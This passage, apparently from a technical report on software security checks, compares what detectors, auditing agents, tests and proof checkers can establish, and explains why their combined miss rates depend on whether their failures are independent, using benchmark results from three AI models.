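### What each check can establish

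| Check | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads one function | The code resembles code with known flaws | Whether an attack is possible in the whole program |
| Agent that audits a project | A flaw exists, if the agent supplies a working attack | Whether there are flaws it did not find |
| Executable security test | The attacks in the test succeed or fail | Other attacks |
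| Static analyser | The text contains a known risky pattern, or none | Whether the pattern is harmful; flaws without a known pattern |
| Comparison with the original program | A patch changes the result for a particular input | Whether the change is intended; whether other attacks still work |
| Proof checker | The program satisfies its specification on every input | Whether the specification includes the security requirement |

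Combining these checks makes sense because they have different gaps, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose one check misses 30% of vulnerabilities and another misses 40%. Multiplying these rates gives 12%, but that is the share that gets past both only if the misses are independent.

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the checks fail independently, meaning that the second misses 40% of the vulnerabilities that got past the first, just as it misses 40% of all vulnerabilities. If both checks tend to miss the same flaws, the second may miss 24 of those 30, or even all 30, in which case it adds nothing. It might also catch all 30. The two miss rates alone show only that the combined rate is between 0% and 30%.

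Checks by different models can be far from independent, as the CWE-bench results show. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon failed all four attempts on 52, 53 and 57 of the 250 tasks, respectively. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about 250 × (52/250) × (53/250) × (57/250) = 2.5 tasks. They all failed on 24, almost ten times as many. Using three agents still helped, since the best one alone left 52 tasks unsolved. Some tasks are harder than others, and the models probably learned from much of the same public code.

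Combining checks also adds false alarms. If two checks each flag 10% of harmless changes, and a flag from either one stops a change, up to 20% of harmless changes will be stopped. If 20 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, the checks could stop as many as 196 harmless changes while catching at most 20 vulnerable ones.

A team can measure the combined miss rate by running both checks on the same set of known vulnerabilities and counting the ones both miss. The rate is likely to be lower when the checks draw on different information, as when an auditing agent is paired with attack tests based on a written security policy. Two agents that have to guess the same unstated policy will probably miss many of the same flaws.
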